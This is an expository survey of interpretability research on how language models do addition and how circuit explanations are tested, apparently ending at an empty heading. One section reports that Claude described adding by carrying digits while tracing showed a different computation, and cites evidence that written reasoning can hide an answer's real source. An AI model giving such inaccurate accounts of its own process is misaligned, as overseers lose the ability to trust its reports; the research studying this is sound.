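The first explanation of how models do arithmetic is that they combine many partial rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour numbers in the nineties, another odd numbers and another numbers that end in 5. Each would add a little to the score of 95, which would be highest because 95 fits more of the patterns than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics"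 and consider it neither a proper algorithm nor memorisation.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, and 91 percent of them fitted at least one type of rule the researchers had defined. Disabling all the neurons that fitted one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

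Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a single algorithm, a version of the clock. They found that three models represent each number by its position on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 units to go round, and on a straight line. Together these form a kind of helix. For 36 + 59, the model adds the positions on each circle:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum implies |
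|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | The answer is odd |
| 5 units | 1/5 turn | 4/5 turn | 1 full turn | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 units | 6/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 1 1/2 turns | It ends in 5 |
| 100 units | 36/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 95/100 turn | Its last two digits are 95 |

The largest circle would be enough to find the last two digits if the model could read it precisely, but 94 and 96 are each only a hundredth of a turn from 95. The smaller circles separate such neighbours, and the straight line separates 95 from 195.

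Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. They replaced the activations for one of the numbers with values calculated from the helix. This had about 86 percent as much effect on the right answer's score as copying in the real activations.

The third account comes from researchers at Anthropic, who in 2025 traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model several generations old. They found two calculations running in parallel. In one, components that respond to "about 36" and "about 60" activate others that stand for a sum near 92. In the other, components that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate one for a sum ending in 5. This last digit seems to come from something like a memorised table of single-digit sums. Together, the two results give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

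### Whether the accounts conflict

The accounts differ largely because Nikankin and colleagues describe single neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation those neurons read and write. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could be one of the rules in the bag and also read the ten-unit circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons rises and falls regularly with the two numbers and their sum, most often with the periods of the four circles. The rough estimate and exact last digit in Claude also resemble two of the rule types, those for ranges and remainders.

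The accounts disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. One procedure handles every sum if the model uses the trigonometric identities of the clock network, whereas if it relies on memorised combinations, such as "6 and 9 give 5", each could be right or wrong independently of the others. Differences between models might explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and so did Kantamneni and Tegmark.

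The evidence does not settle the question. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that models use the identities but could not isolate that step in GPT-J. They say the clock may be one of several methods, and they found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Nikankin and colleagues concede that they looked for types of rule that people can recognise, so they might have missed a shared procedure behind the rules. They add that models which split numbers into single digits may work differently.

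### What Claude reported about its method

The Anthropic researchers also asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation and found the same components as before, which estimated the size of the sum and separately computed its last digit.

The reply describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but Claude used a different one. Training did not require the model's explanation to match its calculation. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, and it separately developed its own way of adding as training reduced its errors.

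A tester who believed the reply would be right about the black-box claim that Claude can add these numbers, but wrong about the mechanism. This is a single example, and tracing can miss pathways, so Claude might also have carried the 1 somewhere the researchers did not see. The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models' written reasoning can leave out the real source of an answer or justify an answer the model had already reached.

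Explanations that a model writes after its answer are the least reliable, because they can't have influenced the answer. If a model writes "15, carry 1" before it answers, it can use those words to calculate the rest, but someone has to check whether it does, for instance by changing the written digit and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Where "addition" fits the network

There is fairly good evidence that, within a single model, "addition" picks out something shared across formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. They searched for the important neurons in each format separately and found a small set common to all three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific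 to one format.

Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. However, these neurons are in the later layers, where the network has already begun to represent the answer, so the copied activations may simply have carried the answer with them. The experiment shows that the model uses these neurons' output in the same way in both formats, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons do the same calculation in both. The search also covered only perceptron neurons in those layers, so the model may use quite different components to read a word problem and an equation.

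The same machinery also does tasks that people wouldn't normally call addition. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that handle both sums and months. In Claude, the component that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in lists of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared around 1960, and the model used the component to predict that the publication year would end in 5. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

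The four operations also share neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation were important for that operation alone, so more than half were also important for at least one other. Inside these models, "addition" seems to name one of several uses of the same mechanism.

### When a circuit is tried on a variant of its task

For other tasks, one name seems to cover several mechanisms. The most systematic evidence is in Rai, Geva and Yao's *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They point out that the usual search averages each connection's importance over a set of questions and returns one circuit, so it cannot show that different questions use different mechanisms.

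For each of four tasks, the researchers wrote variants that differed in one respect, such as wording or length. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, saying what a particular box in a list contains (entity binding), addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. For each variant, they found the circuit made up of the 5 percent of connections that mattered most, then tested it on another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit's faithfulness score fell below that of the tested variant's own circuit by more than chance differences between test questions would explain.

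The table gives the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The results are hardest to interpret when circuits transfer between two variants of a task in only one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box in a list of eight scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last-box circuit scored 0.93 on them. The last-box circuit also did well on first-box questions. It may contain the whole first-box circuit and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

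The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, one such pair was sentences about named people and the same sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 Small, each circuit scored 0.56 to 0.60 on the other's sentences, compared with 0.83 and 0.73 for the sentences' own circuits. But a circuit could also fail by a small margin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last box's circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit.

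The threshold also allowed for chance differences in the test questions but not for chance in the search for the circuit. Two searches on separate halves of the same variant found circuits that shared only 58 percent of their combined connections, so some of the smaller failures might disappear if the researchers repeated the search.

Among the tasks that varied in more than length, borrowed circuits worked best on addition. None of its five pairs failed in both directions, and no borrowed circuit fell short by more than about 0.03. This was true both between sums of two and three numbers and between sums in symbols and in words. But these results come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because the other two were poor at addition or split numbers into several tokens. With so few pairs tested, addition could still have variants that use a different mechanism.

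### One circuit for two tasks

A high faithfulness score does not rule out a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by deliberately searching for one circuit on a set of questions that was half addition and half entity binding. The table gives the faithfulness scores in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Questions used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
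| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit was nearly useless for the other task, but the circuit from the mixed questions did well on both and was no larger than the others. The search had merged two mechanisms into one list of connections rather than finding a new mechanism common to both tasks. Of the connections in the merged circuit, 28 percent appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither.

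This does not always happen. With a cruder method of estimating which connections matter, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that merging can go unnoticed. If it can happen with two tasks as different as these, it can also happen within one task whose variants look alike. A circuit that scores 0.92 on addition might therefore contain one mechanism for adding or several.

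### Splitting, keeping or relativising the name

One response is to split the capability. Rai and colleagues recommend that researchers look for circuits specific to a mechanism and group questions by how the network answers them. A tester would ask separately whether a model can keep track of objects early in a list and objects late in it, instead of asking whether it can keep track of objects in general.

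It is hard to know where to split a capability. Rai and colleagues automatically grouped questions by which connections mattered for each. This largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways, but for the other pairs the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. A group may also have no description that people can understand, and nobody has a good way to assign new questions to groups. Splitting the clock from the pizza would produce two capabilities with the same questions and the same right answers, which few users would want to distinguish.

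Another response is to keep the name for what the mechanisms achieve together. Shah and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system solves and the algorithm it uses. "Addition" names the task, so a bag of heuristics can add if the heuristics together return the right sums. This extends multiple realisability, the idea that different systems can have the same capability through different mechanisms, to different mechanisms within one system.

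The black-box claim still holds under this response, but success on some questions becomes a weaker reason to expect success on others. Suppose a test has 90 questions about early boxes and 10 about the last box, and the model gets all of the first group right and 8 of the second. It scores 98 percent overall but only 80 percent on the last box. In practice, there may be no such gap. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 96 percent of questions about the first box, 98 percent about the fourth and 99 percent about the seventh, even though the circuits for different positions often did not transfer both ways. Researchers can use the circuits to choose which groups of questions to test separately, but they need the test results to know whether the model does worse on one of them.

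A third response is that the number of mechanisms depends on what someone wants to know. The clock and pizza algorithms count as one mechanism for a user who only needs correct remainders. They count as two for an engineer who wants to know which sums a little noise would spoil, because only the pizza algorithm gives weak scores when the numbers being added are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. People choose which question to ask, but whether noise spoils those sums first is a fact about the network.

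This seems the best response for addition, where the same components count as shared or separate depending on whether one asks about the final calculation or about how the model reads the problem. It also doesn't affect the black-box claim, which is only meant to predict right answers on questions like those in the test. Even if we split addition into several capabilities, "98 of 100 correct" would still be true of the test as a whole, but as an average over those capabilities.

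The claim that a circuit explains the capability is easier to refute, because it implies that the same components produce the answers across the whole range of questions. This has held for addition in Llama 3.1 8B in the formats researchers have tried, but not for entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, so anyone making a claim about that circuit has to specify which positions in the list it covers.

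## Whether a circuit explanation is unique

Researchers can find several circuits that produce the same behaviour on the same questions, and several ways to interpret each circuit, all of which pass the usual tests. A circuit explanation therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices, even though the weights are the same whoever examines them. Test scores also depend on choices, since a tester who reports 98 right answers out of 100 has chosen the sums, the prompt and the scoring rule.

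### Two ways to tell whether a sum is odd

The sum of two whole numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd, so 23 + 34 is odd. Let $A$ be 1 if the first number is odd and 0 if it is even, and let $B$ do the same for the second. The function that returns 1 when exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1 is called exclusive-or, or XOR. It can be computed in at least two ways:

- Check that at least one number is odd and that they are not both odd.
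- Check whether only the first is odd or only the second is.

| $A$ | $B$ | At least one | Not both | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | Sum is odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same answer, so only their intermediate values could show which one a network uses. The swapping test of causal abstraction is meant to settle such questions, but one network can pass it for both methods. In this invented example, the first layer has three neurons:

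$$n_1 = \max(0, A - B), \quad n_2 = \max(0, B - A), \quad n_3 = \max(0, A + B - 1)$$

The second layer has two, and the output follows from them:

$$m_1 = n_1 + n_2 + n_3, \quad m_2 = 1 - n_3, \quad \text{output} = \max(0, m_1 + m_2 - 1)$$

Any positive output counts as "odd". The neurons $n_1$ and $n_2$ represent "only $A$" and "only $B$", while $m_1$ and $m_2$ represent "at least one" and "not both".

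Suppose a researcher runs the network on 23 + 34 but replaces $n_1$ with its value from 22 + 34, which is 0. By the second method, neither number is now the only odd one, so the answer should change to "even", and it does. If she instead replaces $m_2$ with its value from 23 + 35, which is also 0, the first method predicts "even", and the network again outputs "even". Every other swap also gives the result the methods predict.

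A researcher who tested only one method would have an explanation that passed every test, but she would be wrong to add that the network doesn't use the other method. These two explanations are compatible, since a full description of the network would mention both layers. The problem is harder when the explanations that pass the tests contradict one another.

### Every circuit in a small network

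In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to list every circuit. They distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", they start from an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values.

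One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. With the first strategy, they found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer for every input on its own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, in which every neuron acts as a logic gate such as "and" or "or", for a total of 45,543 explanations. With the second strategy, they tested only the two methods in the table above and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every swap, including at least one for each method.

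As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. The medians exclude networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one way to place an algorithm.

Some of these explanations hardly differ. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list the four algorithms that passed, out of the 56 XOR formulas they tried. Two of the four use the same pair of neurons and differ only in that the labels 0 and 1 are exchanged, which turns "at least one and not both" into "neither both nor none". The other two repeat a step unnecessarily.

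The first strategy's test was also fairly weak, since a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria, which require researchers to justify leaving a component out, might reduce the number of explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations each, though the number stopped falling at about four functions. A language model does far more than four things, so it may also have fewer alternative explanations, but this experiment can't show how many fewer.

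Studies of language models have found alternative circuits too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of them in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

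The size of the parts a researcher chooses also affects whether a circuit is stable across examples and whether it is specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as perceptron layers, with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits recurred across examples of a task, but largely the same components also appeared in the circuits for other tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

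### When any mapping is allowed

In the invented network, one neuron represents "not both", and its activation is 0 or 1. In trained networks, a value like this is usually spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore train a mapping that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, and convert the result back into activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network for the same task, under five assumptions:

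1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. Because a layer's activations identify the input, an unrestricted mapping can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The network only has to supply the input and output the answer that the mapping has already computed.

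Suppose one network looks up the sums of two-digit numbers in a stored table and another adds the numbers digit by digit, carrying when needed. If both meet the assumptions, then by this standard each also implements the other's method. The claim that a network "calculates the answer and doesn't look it up" would then not distinguish between the two networks.

Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings, because a proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, and an algorithm that checks the order of the two names. Their most flexible mappings made this algorithm fit untrained Pythia models, whose weights were still random, with 100 percent accuracy on swaps. This held for every model size they tried, from 31 to 410 million weights.

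The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they fail the task and so violate the fifth assumption. The result for these networks is therefore purely experimental, and the most likely explanation is that the mapping learned the task during its own training. It didn't learn the task very generally. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names absent from its training examples, and it did poorly.

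### What a linear mapping assumes

Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, typically rotations of the activation space. A rotation changes the directions along which a researcher reads the activations but adds very little computation.

XOR shows why this restriction helps. Suppose someone tries to read "the sum is odd" directly from $A$ and $B$, by checking whether a weighted total $w_1 A + w_2 B$ is above a threshold $t$. For the two odd cases to be above it, both $w_1$ and $w_2$ must exceed $t$, so

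$$w_1 + w_2 > 2t$$

For the two even cases not to be above it, $0 \le t$ and $w_1 + w_2 \le t$, so

$$w_1 + w_2 \le t \le 2t$$

These requirements contradict each other, so no weights satisfy them. Reversing the rule, so that odd sums fall below the threshold, fails in the same way. If a linear mapping can read "the sum is odd" from a later layer, the network must have transformed $A$ and $B$ in a way that made this possible.

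The restriction to linear mappings assumes that networks store the relevant values along straight directions, but some networks don't. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of the activations and its identity in their direction. A linear mapping would not capture this. They knew of no such case in a large language model, though some values in those models need several dimensions, such as numbers represented on circles.

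The choice of mapping can also change where in a network a value seems to be. In one small network that Sutter and colleagues studied, linear mappings found the intermediate values of an algorithm easily in the early layers but not in the third. With flexible mappings, the difference between layers disappeared.

Even a linear mapping can give a false result. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings can link unrelated features in a way that imitates the value a researcher is looking for. In one test, such a mapping made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible mapping.

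Some evidence still favors linear mappings. The 410-million-weight Pythia model began to learn the task with the names after about 3,000 training steps. The linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, while a flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a different reason to restrict mappings. They point out that the theorem revives the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then nearly any object implements nearly any computation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm found with a complicated mapping in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the mapping to control the network. But they deny that every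 such algorithm explains the network's success.

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a good explanation should also apply to inputs beyond those used to find it. This requires a mapping that suits how the network handles new inputs, and linear mappings are justified only to the extent that they meet this requirement. By this standard, the mapping that was perfect on the old names but failed on new ones explains little. This is a better criterion than linearity because researchers can test it without first knowing how a network stores information. But several explanations may still work equally well on new inputs.

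### Whether there is one right explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is one ideal explanation of a network's behaviour, the ur-explanation, which is given in terms of the structures the network learned. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at every layer. On this view, how well an explanation fits is a question about the network, and researchers can get it wrong.

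This definition would exclude some explanations that the swapping test allows. A faithful account of the invented network has to cover all five neurons, but an explanation entirely in terms of "only $A$" and "only $B$" covers two of the three neurons in the first layer and neither neuron in the second.

Their case for the ur-explanation adapts an argument for believing scientific theories, which says it would be a miracle if theories predicted so well without being roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if a network succeeded on new inputs without having learned real structure, or if a researcher's explanation predicted the activations at every layer and survived interventions without roughly matching that structure.

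The argument supports the claim that successful explanations are approximately right, but it gives weaker support to the claim that there is only one. Two explanations could both predict the activations well, and if they described the same structure in different terms, neither success would be a miracle. Also, an explanation stated in terms such as "not both" predicts no activations until someone maps those terms to activations, so the problem of choosing a mapping remains.

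Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge some of this relativity. They tie an explanation's precision to its purpose, and they hold that the best explanation also depends on the concepts people already have and on how precision is measured. How well an explanation fits the model can still be a matter of fact. Whether a map is accurate to within ten metres is a fact about the map and the land, although a hiker and a surveyor need different maps. But because the best explanation depends on these things, the phrase "the explanation of how the model adds" is incomplete in the same way as "the model can add".

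### Explanations at different levels

Many apparent conflicts come from describing the same network at different levels of detail. For example, the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm at a coarse level of description but different ones at a finer level. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to whole fields. It compares research on internal mechanisms to biology, and a proposed theory of how training shapes networks to physics. Biologists' and physicists' accounts of a cell don't compete, because they describe it at different levels.

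*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat the level of explanation as a hypothesis and to check which parts of an explanation stay the same when conditions change. It cites studies in which the algorithm remained fairly stable during training and across model sizes, even though different components carried it out. If this holds for addition, there may be many correct accounts of which components do the adding but only one of the algorithm they carry out.

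The evidence is mixed on whether different circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that structurally different circuits can implement the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether the circuits it found did the same thing and concluded that they were not interchangeable.

The appeal to levels doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, however, because they kept the behaviour and the level of description fixed and still found different algorithms that passed. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control the network. It matters much more if the goal is to say which method the network uses.

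### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose a way to make claims about mechanisms without pretending that they are unique. Researchers should state three things:

- **The estimand**, the exact quantity they want to know.
- **The intervention class**, the kinds of change to the network that would reveal it.
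- **The equivalence class**, the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Someone who only looked at the filings and weighed them would put both in the same class, and only a magnet would separate them. Similarly, the explanations that passed every swap in the XOR experiments form an equivalence class. Unless a further test narrows that class, we can conclude only that the network's method is one of them.

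Joshi and colleagues also sort claims by the kind of causal evidence they need, using a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Kind of evidence | What researchers find | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | That the layer produces the refusals |
| Intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new prompts |
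| Counterfactual | For one prompt the model obeyed, a particular change would have made it refuse | That the same change works on other prompts |

According to Joshi and colleagues, people who search for circuits often have evidence of the second kind but describe it as if it were the third. If ablating a circuit changes the model's answers, researchers have measured the effect of that ablation on the prompts they tested, but they haven't shown that the circuit is the only source of the behaviour.

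Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely impossible to verify without special data. This seems too pessimistic for claims about changing a single activation, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with only that activation changed. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful, because researchers must already know which activations represent harm to test them.

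An intervention can also show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depended on this one, so its effect overstated what the region contributed. Hu and colleagues recommend choosing interventions for which rival accounts of a component make different predictions. If the rival accounts are that a neuron holds "not both" and that it holds "only $A$", a swap for which both predict "even" can't distinguish them, however reliably it produces that result.

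### The choices behind each kind of claim

Claims based on circuits depend on most of the choices that black-box claims do, and on several more:

| Choice | "The model can add" | "The model adds by this circuit" |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which sums and wordings to test | Also which sums to use in the search for the circuit |
| Success | Which answers count, and how many must be right | Also how closely the circuit must match the model |
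| Conditions | Prompt, temperature and tools | Also what replaces an ablated activation |
| Parts | What counts as the model | Also whether to look for neurons, layers or directions |
| Mapping | How to read the output as a number | Also how to read activations as steps of an algorithm |
| What stays open | How the model gets its answers | Which of the explanations that pass is right |

The mapping from activations to meanings makes the largest difference. By convention, "57" means fifty-seven, but no convention determines which activations mean "not both".

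A flexible mapping between a network and an algorithm is like a prompt that contains the answer. If any mapping is allowed, a network implements almost any algorithm, just as a model can do almost anything if any prompt is allowed. In both cases, researchers have to limit which mappings or prompts they allow, and then test the claim on new questions. Setting these limits in advance keeps the result from depending on what they hope to find.

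## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts behaviour better than tests do

Explanations that pass the same intervention tests may still predict different behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system whose handling of gender might depend on gender itself or on a person's profession as a stand-in for it. Other researchers can reproduce the evidence for both explanations, so only testing where their predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs can show which one to act on.

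Tests also let us predict behaviour. A model that got 98 of 100 random sums right will probably get most of the other 8,000 right too. But nobody can tell from the score which ones it will miss, or how it will do when users make typing errors. Information from inside the network might help predict both.

The claim that knowing the mechanism helps predict behaviour could mean three things. Internal information of any kind might improve predictions. Information about components that cause the answer might improve them more than information about components that merely correlate with it. Or a full circuit account might improve them more than either.

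### Predicting which answers are wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which questions Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer correctly. They used five tasks: completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction.

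The researchers then changed details that should not matter. They replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, used names from another language, added typing errors or rephrased the question. Rephrasing the sentences about two people lowered the model's accuracy from 98 to 71 percent. A tester who saw this drop would know that the model is less reliable with the new wording, but not which answers to distrust.

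One existing way to find the doubtful answers is to use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. Another is to train a probe on right and wrong answers to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, whether the answer will be right. Huang and colleagues proposed two methods that start from an algorithm the model is known to use and the place where it stores the algorithm's intermediate values.

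The first is **counterfactual simulation**. In the sentences about two people, the intermediate value is whether the answer is the first name or the second. Suppose this value should be "second" for a new sentence. The researchers copy the activations that should hold it from the new sentence into a sentence about Anna and Tom that the model completes correctly. If the activations do hold "second", the model should now print "Tom". The researchers repeat this with several other sentences, and the more often it works, the more they trust the model's answer to the new sentence.

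The second method, **value probing**, requires less computation. It uses a simple classifier to read the value, "first" or "second", from the same activations. If the classifier's confidence is low, the method predicts that the network will answer incorrectly.

The researchers scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows two of the tasks, each with one of its changes:

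| Method | Two people | Names in another language | Prices | Lira sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the causal variable | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best under eight of the ten changes the researchers tried, and they reported an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Part of this lead may come from extra computation, because the method runs the model several more times for each question.

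Comparing the two ordinary probes is fairer, since they differ only in where they read the activations. Averaged over the ten changes, the probe on the causal variable scored 0.78 and the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.71, so causal information helped, but by less than the best method's results suggest. The two probes did equally well on the exam questions and the instruction task, probably because the causal variable was already at the end of the prompt.

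The same figures are mixed evidence on whether internal information in general improves prediction. On familiar questions, the probe at the end of the prompt averaged 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the model's confidence. After the changes, confidence averaged 0.72 and the probe no longer did better. Activations chosen without regard to their causal role helped mainly where testing was already easy.

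Huang and colleagues did not compare their methods with an obvious behavioural alternative: asking each question in several wordings and checking whether the answers agree. Their methods also require someone to know the algorithm, and exam questions on law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format. On the original exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence (0.79 against 0.81).

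### Heads that predict a rule they do not carry out

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal how it will behave. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found a counterexample in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted every training example. Under the first, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from left to right. The string "())(" passes the first rule but fails the second.

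All the models got at least 99 percent of ordinary strings right. On strings where the two rules give different answers, most consistently followed one rule or the other, while a few judged by the first bracket alone. A tester with only ordinary strings could not have told these groups apart.

Li and colleagues could often tell which models would follow the nesting rule on the new strings by examining their attention on ordinary strings alone. In some models, an attention head treated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones differently from the rest, and these models usually followed the rule.

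The researchers found a similar result in 79 models that turned statements into questions. For "The unicorn that does sleep can wait", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Does the unicorn that sleep can wait?" One that moves the main auxiliary produces "Can the unicorn that does sleep wait?" A model's attention patterns on sentences where both rules give the same question predicted which rule it would follow on sentences where they give different ones.

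The researchers then ablated the bracket models' attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with the rarer of two types of bracket head became worse at applying the nesting rule, while models with the more common type became better. The more common heads had therefore been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would apply it. Ablating the heads in the question models had almost no effect.

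The more common heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where a trait can be a good predictor because it has the same origin as the thing it predicts. For example, researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers without supposing that hair colour affects pain.

The two studies tested different kinds of prediction, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers a single model would get wrong. Li and colleagues predicted which of two known rules a model would follow, and confirmed the pattern in a large group of models trained on the same task. Someone assessing a newly released language model has no such group to compare it with and seldom knows the possible rules in advance. Causal information is safer to rely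 on in that situation, although the bracket models show that it isn't always necessary.

The bracket models also show a weakness in the usual causal evidence. Ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on the strings that separate the rules. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ablates components on familiar inputs may therefore misjudge which components will matter on new inputs.

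### Altered olympiad problems

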